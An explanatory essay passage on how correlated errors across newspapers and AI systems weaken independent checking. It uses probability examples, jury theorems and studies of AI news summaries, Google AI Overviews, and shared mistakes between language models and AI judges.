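The effective number describes only the spread of errors on stories that all the sources cover. If the town closed eighteen of its papers, it would also lose the stories that only those papers covered. The effective number also depends on which stories are used to estimate r. The papers' errors may be nearly independent on council meetings but almost identical on foreign wars, where they all print the same agency's copy.

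### Checking a second source

Few readers compare twenty papers, but many see two. If the first paper has a story wrong, the chance that the second also has it wrong is:

p + r(1 − p)

If two papers each get a story wrong with probability p, and their errors have correlation r, the probability that the second is wrong when the first is wrong is the probability that both are wrong, p² + r p(1 − p), divided by p. With p = 5%, this is 5% when r is 0 and 62% when r is 0.6. Out of 1,000 stories, the first paper gets 50 wrong. The second paper gets 47 or 48 of those right if r is 0, but only 19 if r is 0.6.

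Agreement between two papers is weaker evidence that a story is correct when their errors are correlated. A single report has a 5% chance of being wrong. If a second paper agrees and its errors are unrelated, the chance falls to about 0.3%, but with a correlation of r = 0.6 it falls only to about 3.2%. The correlation also means the papers conflict on 3.8% of stories instead of 9.5%, so a reader may well conclude that they have become more reliable.

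Those last figures assume that when two papers are both wrong, they tell the same false story, but their errors can differ. For example, one may report that the maternity ward will close in March and the other that it has already closed. The reader then notices a conflict, though neither paper is right. Suppose two wrong papers tell the same false story half the time. With r = 0.6, out of 100 stories that the first paper got wrong, the second repeats the falsehood in 31, tells a different one in 31 and is correct in 38.

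The same-answer rate therefore measures something different from r. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that, on one multiple-choice test, pairs of models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. That figure doesn't measure how often both were wrong. Multiple-choice tests also offer only a few wrong answers, whereas a summary can get a story wrong in many ways.

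Asking the same chatbot again instead of consulting a second source exposes only the errors that vary from one answer to the next. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, draw a similar distinction for models trained on a single dataset. Retraining with fresh randomness can help when the failure came from chance in the training procedure, but only more data will help when the data was unrepresentative.

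### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting many sources over one comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. If the members of a group vote independently on a yes-or-no question, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. Even with just three newspapers, each independently wrong 5% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 0.7% of the time.

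The theorem depends on independence. With r = 0.6, the majority of three papers is wrong 3.3% of the time in the version of the town with shared reports and 4.6% in the version with misleading stories, so the reader gains little from buying three papers. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves, for a simple model of correlated sources, that the majority's error rate stays above a fixed level however many sources are added. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent models of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

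In *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) explain why real juries don't become infallible as they grow. Condorcet's argument assumes that each juror has a separate piece of evidence, but jurors in a courtroom all see the same evidence. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, every juror may draw the same wrong conclusion. Dietrich and List prove that a larger jury gets better at interpreting the evidence, but its reliability can't exceed the probability that the evidence points to the truth. Similarly, if twenty newspapers or chatbots rely on one agency report that has a 97% chance of being right, their majority has at most about a 97% chance of being right.

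The theorem still fails when applied to a single story on which the newspapers share a misleading press release. Given everything they have in common on that story, their remaining mistakes may well be independent, but most of them are more likely to be wrong than right, which breaks Condorcet's other assumption. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) argues that this tension between independence and competence affects most theorems of this kind.

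### When a more accurate shared source makes everyone worse off

So far the shared source has been exactly as accurate as the ones it replaced. In practice people usually switch because the new source is better. Even then, the occasional failure may be larger, and Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that people don't always gain on average.

They consider two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. The theorem requires two conditions:

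- When two independent rankings of equal accuracy disagree about who is best, the first choice in either ranking is better on average than the second choice in that ranking.
- The firm that hires second does better on average if the firm that went first used a less accurate ranking.

Under these conditions, however good the human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will prefer whatever its rival does. Yet both firms would do better on average if each used its own human evaluators instead.

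The result arises because each firm's choice of method affects the other firm. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice, with no independent opinion to correct a mistake. Kleinberg and Raghavan find a level of accuracy at which this drawback cancels the algorithm's advantage, so a firm whose rival uses the algorithm gains nothing by choosing one method over the other. But the choice still affects the rival, which loses better candidates when the firm is better informed. If the algorithm is very slightly more accurate than this, both firms adopt it and end up worse off than when neither used it.

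The loss may be small. In one of their examples with three candidates it is about 4%, and in another with three firms each firm's average result falls from about 0.552 to 0.551. The conditions also fail for some patterns of ranking error, including a standard one under which sharing the algorithm makes no difference. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that firms choosing selfishly will still get at least half the best achievable total value, for any number of firms and rankings. (This paper is by Robert Kleinberg, not Jon Kleinberg, who proved the original theorem.) The proof assumes that no candidate has negative value and that each ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one.

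Of the theorem's assumptions, competition fails most clearly for news. Only one firm can hire the best candidate, but a reader who learns the correct date of the council's review doesn't prevent a neighbour from learning it too. Suppose the whole town switches from papers that are wrong 5% of the time to a single summariser that is wrong 4% of the time. The average number of people misled per story falls from 5,000 to 4,000, but if the papers' errors were unrelated, the standard deviation of the share misled rises from 4.9 percentage points to 19.6. Readers still face a trade-off between a better average and worse bad days, and the theorem gives no reason to think that the average itself gets worse.

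When someone gives up a separate newspaper for the summariser, their neighbours also have one fewer person who might correct them. The theorem doesn't cover this loss, which depends on how often people compare what they have read.

The theorem probably fits newsrooms better than readers, because newsrooms compete for stories. If several editors used the same model to rank tips from the public, they might all chase the same few and miss a good story that the model had ranked low.

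### When a shared failure does more harm

The effect of correlated errors on expected harm depends on how harm grows with the number of people misled. If each person who believes a false report about bin collections misses one collection, correlation doesn't change the expected total. But harm may grow faster than the number misled. If it grows with the square of that number, the town's expected harm is about 6.6 times as high with r = 0.6 as with unrelated errors.

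Harm can also depend on a threshold. Suppose a false report of a petrol shortage empties the pumps if half the town believes it. This practically never happens when the papers' errors are unrelated, but it happens on 5% of such stories when all the papers err together. If the readers of a single paper are enough to empty the pumps, unrelated errors cause a shortage on 64% of such stories, while fully shared errors still cause one on only 5%. Shared errors are therefore safer when a small group can do most of the damage.

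The threshold is clearly high for elections, because scattered mistakes about the candidates partly cancel out, while a shared mistake pushes everyone who believes it in the same direction. Before election night in 2000, the American networks' shared projection models had miscalled only one major race in ten years, according to Shepard. The networks rarely told viewers that they all relied on the same service. *The Voter News Service and the 2000 Election Night Calls* concludes that this created the impression that five networks had reached identical results through independent research. Viewers therefore didn't know to discount the agreement.

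In a panic, people react to each other as well as to the news. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) models people who want to act on the facts but also to act alike. If they have no useful information of their own, more public information always helps them. If they do have independent sources, it can help or harm them, because they may give the public report too much weight knowing that everyone else has seen it. Svensson (2006) disputed how often the harmful case arises, arguing that the model supports more transparency. The 2002 model still seems closer to news than hiring does, particularly in financial markets.

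A false headline moved the stock market in this way on 7 April 2025. The headline was that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs on every country except China. The claim began on X, CNBC put it in an on-screen banner, and Reuters then published it, citing CNBC. A trader who checked CNBC against Reuters would have found the same claim in both, but no independent confirmation. Stocks swung by $2.4 trillion in ten minutes, according to NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion-dollar market swings* (2025). Even a trader who doubted the headline had a reason to buy quickly, since other people were buying.

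Emergencies leave little time for checking, and some decisions can't be reversed. The tsunami warning that Grok reported as cancelled stayed in force until after 10:30 that night, though the danger subsided without major damage. Someone who wrongly believes the danger has passed may still leave if they see their neighbours loading their cars, but they won't see that if the neighbours believed the same wrong answer. The Star also reports that users complained of inaccurate warnings in Google's AI Overviews, so a second AI product may not have been a reliable check.

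### When a shared failure is easier to repair

A mistake that reaches the whole town is more likely to be seen by somebody who recognises it. Suppose one reader in 10,000 would spot a given error and report it. If twenty papers each make a mistake on a different story, each mistake reaches 5,000 people and has about a 39% chance of being reported, so roughly twelve of the twenty go unreported. If all the papers make the same mistake on one story, it reaches 100,000 people, and somebody will almost certainly report it. If the mistake came from a shared source, one correction there can then replace twenty separate ones.

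This calculation assumes that readers are equally good at spotting shared and independent errors. That is true of someone who was at the council meeting, but not of someone who would notice an error only if another paper disagreed, because papers that share an error don't disagree about it.

Errors are corrected fastest when someone who knows the truth has a strong reason to speak up. The White House denied the tariff report, and Reuters withdrew its story. According to PolitiFact, CNBC corrected the report on air within about 20 minutes. Less dramatic errors may last much longer. Kleinberg and Raghavan warn that a shared algorithm can keep doing a little harm without any shock that would draw attention to it. A summariser that regularly leaves out details such as the council's planned review could mislead many people without giving any of them an obvious reason to complain.

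## How an AI news summary goes wrong

### Apple's news alerts

In December 2024, iPhones displayed an alert under the BBC's name with the words "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Police had recently arrested Mangione on suspicion of killing Brian Thompson, chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. He had not shot himself, and the BBC had not reported that he had. Apple's software had produced the alert by condensing several BBC notifications, including stories from Syria and South Korea, into one line, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence botched a notification summary about Luigi Mangione*.

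Apple had introduced these summaries a few weeks earlier with iOS 18.1, an iPhone software update. Mediaite's *Apple Suspends AI News Alerts After False BBC Story* describes two more false alerts with the BBC's logo. One said Luke Littler had won the world darts final before he had played it, and the other said the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. The programmer Willison (2024) noted on his blog that a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had become "Netanyahu arrested".

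The BBC complained to Apple, which at first declined to comment, according to Silicon UK's *BBC Complains To Apple Over Misleading AI-Generated Headlines*. Apple later told the BBC that the summaries were optional and that it was improving them using feedback from users, according to heise online's *Confusing AI summaries*. It also promised an update that would make clearer when its own software had written an alert. A clearer label would have helped the BBC's reputation more than the reader, who would still have seen a false headline. In January 2025 Apple switched off the summaries for news and entertainment apps but kept them for others, according to MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025).

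Apple brought back its news summaries in a test version of iOS 26 in July 2025, with a warning in red: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information." AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26* notes that no other type of app had such a warning. Apple released the feature to all users that autumn, with a footer attributing each summary to Apple Intelligence. 9to5Mac reports that the models appeared to have improved, though Apple had said little about what it had changed.

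Apple's software writes the summaries on the phone. Two people with the same unread BBC notifications may well have seen the same false line, but someone who had already opened one of the notifications could have seen a different summary. Apple had no central copy of the false line to correct, and the BBC could not recall it.

A tendency in the model can still affect everyone who uses it. Apple's on-device model summarises text on hundreds of millions of devices, according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*. For *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), the non-profit AI Forensics tested the model on 200 computer-generated news stories. The summaries mentioned the main character's ethnicity 53% of the time when that person was White, 64% when Black and over 80% when Hispanic or Asian. The test used Apple's interface for app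 developers, so summaries in real news alerts may differ somewhat. Readers would struggle to notice this kind of fault, because every alert could be accurate.

### Finding the articles

Chatbots have more chances to go wrong than Apple's alerts, because they first have to find something to summarise. The largest collection of examples comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news in 14 languages in May and June 2025, then checked the answers.

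Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a maternity ward, and the chatbot finds an article from last year, when the council planned to close the ward. If the council has since dropped the plan, a faithful summary of that article will be wrong. Copilot made this kind of mistake when the BBC asked it about bird flu, reporting that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and citing a BBC article from 2006. When the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked who had won the legislative elections, Copilot gave the results from 2024, although Portugal had voted again the month before.

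Outdated facts can also come from the model's training. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each gave at least one broadcaster an answer naming Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot included the date of Francis's death in the same answer. The models had probably been trained on text written while he was alive and failed to prioritise newer pages, though the researchers did not test this.

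AI news summaries can also go wrong by relying on sources that are unsuitable whatever their date. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini based part of its answer on a satirical radio segment, including a lewd joke. In Czechia, ChatGPT and Copilot both cited a website that, according to the Czech broadcaster, military intelligence had identified as a source of Russian disinformation.

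Faults in retrieval are likely to recur across users, because a product generally searches the same collection of pages for everyone. People who ask about the ward on the same day will probably get the same old article, until the search system picks up a newer one. But language and location can change the result. ChatGPT told Radio-Canada that Donald Trump's trade war was aimed mainly at Canada and Mexico, while Perplexity told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that it was aimed mainly at the European Union. The products also differed, and each broadcaster had asked for its own coverage, so the example doesn't show which difference mattered.

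### Choosing the passages

Once the system has the right article, it selects which facts to keep. It may leave out a central fact, such as the council's planned review, without stating anything false.

Copilot similarly left out important facts when the Italian broadcaster Rai asked about the recovery of the Bayesian, a sunken yacht. It did not mention that a diver had died during the operation almost a month earlier, or that the death had caused a long delay. In another case, it drew on an article about a radio debate but reported only one side. Reviewers found significant problems with missing context in 23% of Copilot's answers, compared with around 10% for the other three assistants. The Swedish broadcaster SVT suggested that this was because Copilot gave the shortest answers. If so, some omissions result from the answer length a company chooses for its product, and they will affect most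 of its users.

An experiment with video suggests that omissions can be very consistent. Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) found that 19 of 20 summaries of a short video left out its main event, a collision. The summaries came from two AI systems, so trying again or switching to the other system would not have helped much. But this was only one video, and a news article is easier to summarise because it states what happened in words, whereas the systems had to recognise the collision in the pictures before they could report it.

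When an assistant chooses passages from several articles, it may also pick some from earlier versions of the same agency report. The Finnish broadcaster Yle found that the assistants often combined articles published at different times into one misleading account. All four had trouble reporting the death toll of the 2025 Myanmar earthquake in several languages, although the toll was no longer changing quickly when the journalists asked.

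### Compressing

Shortening a sentence is most likely to remove the words that limit its claim. The Netanyahu headline lost the word "warrant" this way. After the Myanmar earthquake, the US Geological Survey estimated a 35% probability that between 10,000 and 100,000 people had died. Gemini told the Spanish broadcaster RTVE only that the agency had initially estimated that the toll could exceed 10,000. This wasn't strictly false, but readers couldn't tell that the agency thought a toll between 10,000 and 100,000 was less likely than not.

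Dropping a qualifier can also reverse the impression a statistic gives. ChatGPT's answer to VRT was that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, or about 11%. In fact, researchers had recorded 219 events but had enough information to investigate only 29, and found that climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%.

Compression can also distort the relationship between two events. When the German broadcaster ZDF asked about Musk's alleged salute, Copilot's answer implied that the controversy had led him to resign as an adviser to Trump. The BBC asked about Peter Sullivan, who had spent more than 38 years in prison before a court quashed his murder conviction. ChatGPT answered that the police had reopened their investigation after his exoneration, but according to the BBC article it cited, they had done so while the appeal was under way. The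 BBC's reviewer called this unfair to the police.

How often such an error recurs depends on how strongly the model favours the wrong reading. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that AI Overviews can differ between identical searches made seconds apart, and Popular Science's *Study* notes that a wrong answer can become right when someone repeats the search. The model might misread an ambiguous sentence in some runs and not others, but repeating the search won't help with a sentence the model nearly always misreads.

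### Rewording

Companies usually want their summarisers to use fresh wording, but direct quotations have to stay exact. Of the 1,053 answers in the EBU and BBC study that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which quoted least. In an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" and kept the quotation marks. It also included two quotations that the BBC could not find anywhere.

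A summariser can also attribute a statement to the wrong source. ChatGPT attributed a remark about Ukraine's minerals deal to President Volodymyr Zelensky, although the article it cited correctly named the economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko. Gemini listed SVT among the critics of Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, when SVT had only reported what critics said. Perplexity found nothing about Musk's alleged salute on the website of the Georgian broadcaster GPB, and concluded that, according to GPB, there had been no salute.

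AI summaries can also go wrong by adding material. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked Perplexity how long Vladimir Putin had been president, the answer also named five of his children without giving a source. CBC's reviewer worried that readers would attribute this claim to CBC, because the answer cited CBC articles elsewhere.

Invented details probably vary more between runs than errors caused by outdated pages do. If a summary invents a quotation from a council, a second reader is unlikely to get exactly the same quotation, but may still believe the council made a statement it never made.

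### Display

A reader who opens the sources can catch some of these faults, if the links work and lead to the right page. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all gave the Norwegian broadcaster NRK links to pages that did not exist, some of which appeared to be on NRK's own website. NRK feared that readers would think it had quietly deleted articles on controversial subjects. Fortune (2025) reports similar results from a Columbia University study, which also found AI search tools citing syndicated or copied versions of articles instead of the originals.

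Fluent writing also hides uncertainty. The four assistants refused to answer only 17 of the 3,113 questions in the full EBU and BBC study. Reviewers complained that the assistants filled gaps with explanation when a good journalist would have said that nobody yet knew the answer.

Readers may also blame the publisher for errors in an AI summary it didn't write. In a BBC survey, 42% of British adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors. Unlike a random wording error, a misleading layout reaches everyone who uses that version of the product, including those whose summaries are accurate.

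### How often the broadcasters found faults

The EBU and BBC based their main results on 30 questions that every broadcaster asked, about subjects such as tariffs, climate change and the pope. The journalists used the free versions of the four assistants and told them to use the broadcaster's own coverage where possible. They then rated each answer for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and any added opinion that readers might attribute to the broadcaster.

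Of the 2,709 answers rated, 45% had at least one significant problem, and 81% had a problem of some kind. Sourcing was the most common fault, with significant problems in 31% of answers. Significant inaccuracies appeared in 20%, and 14% seriously lacked context.

Gemini accounts for much of the 31% sourcing figure. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Gemini often named the broadcaster as a source but linked to another outlet's article or gave no link. The EBU and BBC suggest that the instruction to use particular sources may have prompted this. Few ordinary users add such an instruction, so the 31% may overstate how often they would meet sourcing problems. The accuracy results are harder to discount, since all four assistants had accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of their answers.

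The share of answers with a significant problem also ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters. Some of that variation probably reflects differences in language and in how strict the reviewers were. The broadcasters had a stake in the outcome, because the same publication calls for publishers to have more control over how AI companies use their work. Even so, many of the examples are factual errors that anyone can check.

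The rate of problems varied widely between questions. Reviewers found significant problems other than sourcing in 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war and 47% of those about deaths in Myanmar, but in only 9% of those about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. The assistants therefore tended to struggle with the same stories, as in the earlier version of the town where most of the papers get the same few misleading stories wrong. But two answers about the same story can have different faults, and each broadcaster put each question to each assistant only once, so these figures don't show how often a particular mistake would recur.

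The BBC had run a smaller study six months earlier. Among answers that the BBC itself reviewed, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. The share with significant inaccuracies fell from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance, because the BBC reviewed 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. The two rounds also used different versions of some products, and the companies have released newer models since.

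### The Oumi test of AI Overviews

The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to test Google's AI Overviews. Oumi used SimpleQA, OpenAI's test for language models, which has more than 4,000 difficult factual questions with known answers. Oumi's software entered the questions into Google and saved the AI Overviews and the passages they cited. Oumi then used one language model to check whether each overview answered the question correctly, and another to check whether the cited passages supported each statement in the overview.

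Each round covered 4,326 searches. Overviews were correct 85% of the time in October 2025, when they ran on Google's Gemini 2 model, and 91% in February 2026, after the switch to Gemini 3. Over the same period, the share of correct overviews that their sources did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. In February, only 39% of all overviews were both correct and fully supported.

Sometimes Google found the right page and misread it. In one overview, it linked to the website of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but reported no record of his induction. Asked about the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, Google cited a suitable tourism page but named the Neuse River instead of the Little River. It also gave the wrong opening year for the Bob Marley Museum after drawing on three conflicting sources: a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia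 page.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers, that people don't search for the kind of thing it tests, and that an AI model did the grading. A spokesperson said the study had "serious holes" (The Deep View, *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, 2026).

Oumi's reply to the first objection is fairly convincing. Google prefers a corrected version of the question set, but Oumi points out that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three percentage points. Even if the corrected version raised the overviews' score by all three points, about 6% of them would still have been wrong. Oumi also had a person check its AI judges and found few mistakes, though one of the checks covered only 25 overviews.

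The objection that the test questions differ from what people usually search for is harder to answer. According to The Decoder, the set contains only questions that at least one AI model had already failed, so everyday searches are probably easier. News searches may be harder in another way, because facts such as a death toll can change by the hour, unlike a museum's opening year. The Decoder also notes that Oumi did not test whether ordinary search results would have given people more accurate answers.

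### Tens of millions of errors an hour

Many headlines about the Oumi test gave a far more dramatic number. According to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews*, Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, which could mean tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and a 9% error rate would make about 51 million of those wrong.

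This assumes that every search produces an AI Overview, but in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), only 13.7% of trending searches did. If that share held for all searches and the error rate stayed the same, Google would produce about 7 million wrong overviews an hour. That estimate is unreliable too, because half of the trending searches were about sport. TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews* gives 600 million wrong answers a day, or 25 million an hour, which would be about right if half of all searches produced an overview.

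All of these totals are also based on the assumption that ordinary searches are as difficult as SimpleQA questions, and they don't show how many people received the same error.

### Claims that the sources do not support

Xu and colleagues used searches closer to the ones people make. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026 they ran 55,393 searches that Google listed as trending in the United States, and 7,583 of them produced an AI Overview. They used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the full text of the pages the overview cited.

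They found that 11.0%, or about one claim in nine, did not have proper support. This combines three kinds of fault:

- For 7.0% of claims, none of the cited pages mentioned the point at all.
- For 2.7%, a cited page contradicted the claim. One overview had the Artemis II spacecraft orbiting the Moon, for example, when the cited reports described it looping around without entering orbit.
- For 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with each other.

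Only the 7.0% are unsupported claims in the strict sense.

The grading seems sound, since two people reviewed 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98. The bigger problem is that the researchers could not read everything Google had cited. They left out social media and video pages, which some claims may have relied on. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. Live information also caused false alarms. An overview might give the correct temperature, but the weather page could have changed by the time the researchers saved it. The 11.0% is therefore better treated as an upper limit.

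Only 7.5% of political searches produced an overview, but 93.7% of the claims in those overviews were supported, which is better than average. The websites that Google's overviews cited were also fairly credible, with an average score of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.65 for the ordinary results on the first page. But overviews with more credible sources were hardly any better supported. This suggests that many of the faults arise after Google has found the articles, and that better sources alone won't fix them.

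### Why the rates differ

| Study | What the product had to do | What counted as a fault | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC | Answer a news question, preferably from one broadcaster's coverage | Any significant problem | 45% of answers |
| EBU and BBC | Same | Significant inaccuracy | 20% of answers |
| Oumi, February 2026 | Answer a difficult trivia question | Wrong answer to the question | 9% of overviews |
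| Oumi, February 2026 | Same | Claim that the cited passages do not support | 33% of claims |
| Xu and colleagues | Respond to a trending search | Claim without proper support on the cited pages | 11% of claims |
| Xu and colleagues | Same | At least one such claim | 58% of overviews |

The last two rows come from the same data. An overview contained about 13 claims on average, so even a low rate of unsupported claims leaves most overviews with at least one. A newspaper could truthfully report either that 89% of the claims in Google's overviews are supported by their sources or that most of the overviews contain a claim that isn't.

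Oumi's rate of 33% is three times Xu and colleagues' 11%, although both groups studied AI Overviews in early 2026. Much of the gap probably comes from how much of each source the two groups checked. Oumi checked claims only against the passages Google highlighted and the page's title and address, while Xu and colleagues used the whole page. If the highlighted passage covers the council's vote and the next paragraph covers the review, a claim about the review would fail Oumi's test but pass Xu and colleagues'. Oumi's questions were also more obscure.

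Accuracy figures also differ because Oumi marked an overview as correct if it answered the question, even if it got something else wrong, while the broadcasters' reviewers assessed the whole answer. One overview in Oumi's test gave the right age at death for the baseball player Dick Drago but the wrong date. Some of the broadcasters' questions, such as whether Orbán is a dictator, also have no agreed answer.

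None of these studies measured how well AI condenses an article the reader has already chosen. That task should be easier, because the system can't fetch an outdated page or combine five reports from different days, though it can still drop a qualifier or leave out the main point. An audit of browser summaries, covered two sections below, comes closer to measuring it. Apple's alerts also involved no search, but they had to fit several stories into a single line. The known cases are complaints about individual alerts, which don't show how often the alerts were wrong.

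### What people remember

A false summary does lasting harm only if people absorb it. Sim, Eiger and Kohno tested this with 328 people and found that misleading summaries of a video changed what viewers remembered of it. Those viewers had watched the collision themselves, but most people who read about the council vote were not there. They have nothing to compare the summary with, so it may become their only account of what happened.

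In another experiment, reported in PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, people who read a misleading AI summary recalled only slightly more false details than those who received accurate information or no AI help, and the difference could have been chance. Misleading conversations with a chatbot had the strongest effect. People who get their news by asking a chatbot follow-up questions may therefore be at more risk than those who only read summaries.

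People may also underestimate how much a summary has affected them. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants saw AI summaries alongside user reviews. They mostly said the reviews were more helpful, but the AI summary influenced them more than the reviews about twice as often as they ranked it more helpful. The experiment didn't involve news, where people may be more careful. If the result applies to news, a warning like Apple's red text may achieve little, because many readers already distrust AI summaries and are influenced by them anyway.

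## Whether different AI models make the same mistakes

A reader who doubts ChatGPT's account of a council vote can put the same question to Gemini. The second answer may seem like an independent check because a different company built Gemini. Software engineers once hoped to get similar independence by having several teams write the same program separately. The teams would presumably make different mistakes, so engineers could use the output that most versions produced.

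Knight and Leveson tested whether different programs written for the same task fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and the researchers ran every version on a million test inputs. Each version was very reliable, but two or more failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures had been unrelated.

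AI-written programs behave in much the same way. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which a vote among three AI-written versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another experiment, combining models improved reliability, but by less than half as much as it would have if the models' errors had been independent.

### Agreement on wrong answers

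The 60% same-answer rate mentioned earlier comes from Kim and colleagues, who compared more than 350 language models on three datasets. Two come from public leaderboards that rank models by their scores on multiple-choice exams. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, runs one, and Stanford University runs the other, called HELM. For the third, the researchers had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions.

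| | Hugging Face | HELM | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 | 20 |
| Items | 12,032 questions, mostly with ten options | 14,042 questions with four options | 1,800 pairs of résumé and job |
| Same wrong answer when both models were wrong | 42.3% | 60% | |
| The same, if models picked wrong answers at random | 12.7% | 33.3% | |
| Extra agreement if one company made both models | 6.6 points | 2.2 points | No clear effect |
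| Extra agreement if both models had the same architecture | 7.6 points | | |

Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, and 97.5% of pairs on HELM, agreed on wrong answers more often than they would have by chance. In the most extreme case, Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, so comparing their answers would have revealed almost none of these shared errors. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

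The hiring task has no answer key, so the researchers rated 450 of the pairs themselves and treated the gap between a model's rating and theirs as the model's error. The errors of typical models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of that correlation may come from mistakes in the human ratings. If a person rated one résumé too harshly, all 20 models would seem too generous about it.

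The same-answer rate rose with accuracy as well as with shared origins. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the expected rate was 13.5 points higher on HELM, about six times the effect of a shared company, and 5 points higher on Hugging Face. The best models from the leading companies, which people are most likely to compare, may therefore be among the least independent.

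Choosing a model from another company seems to reduce the correlation, but it may not catch many more errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 models on true and false claims, estimating each model's verdict from its internal activity as well as from its written answer. With one way of reading that activity, the error correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, yet the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, pairs from different families did slightly worse.

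How often two models make the same mistake depends on how often each is wrong and on the correlation between their errors. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors are unrelated, both accept 4% of them. A correlation of 0.26 raises this to 8.2%, and a correlation of 0.36 to 9.8%. Across the pairs in the study, the figure ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of a second model matters a great deal, but its family is a poor guide to that choice.

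AI models can share most of their mistakes and still disagree often enough to make consulting several of them useful. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Someone who consulted all 15 would usually have seen the correct answer but would not have known which one it was.

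### Allowing for accuracy

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only the questions that both models got wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use all the questions and subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

Similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

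A score of 0 means that two models agree as often as they would if their errors were unrelated, and 1 is the maximum. For example, if two models are each right on 90% of four-option questions and their errors are unrelated, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%. They pick the same wrong option on a third of that 1%, so their expected agreement is 81.3%. If they actually agree on 88%, their score is about 0.36. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, so it can distinguish a confident answer from a near-guess.

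Goel and colleagues calculated this score for 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar errors. If the trend has continued, today's models make far fewer mistakes than those in either study, but models from different companies may share a larger proportion of the mistakes that remain.

Some of this trend could come from faults in the exams. When an answer key is wrong, all the models that give the right answer are marked wrong for the same answer. These false errors make up a larger share of a model's recorded errors as it makes fewer real ones.

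### When one model grades another

Shared errors also affect AI judges, the language models that developers use to grade other models' output. Kim and colleagues tested this by using the judge's own answers as the answer key, so any mistake that another model shared with the judge counted as correct. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge that gets a question wrong marks the right answer wrong.

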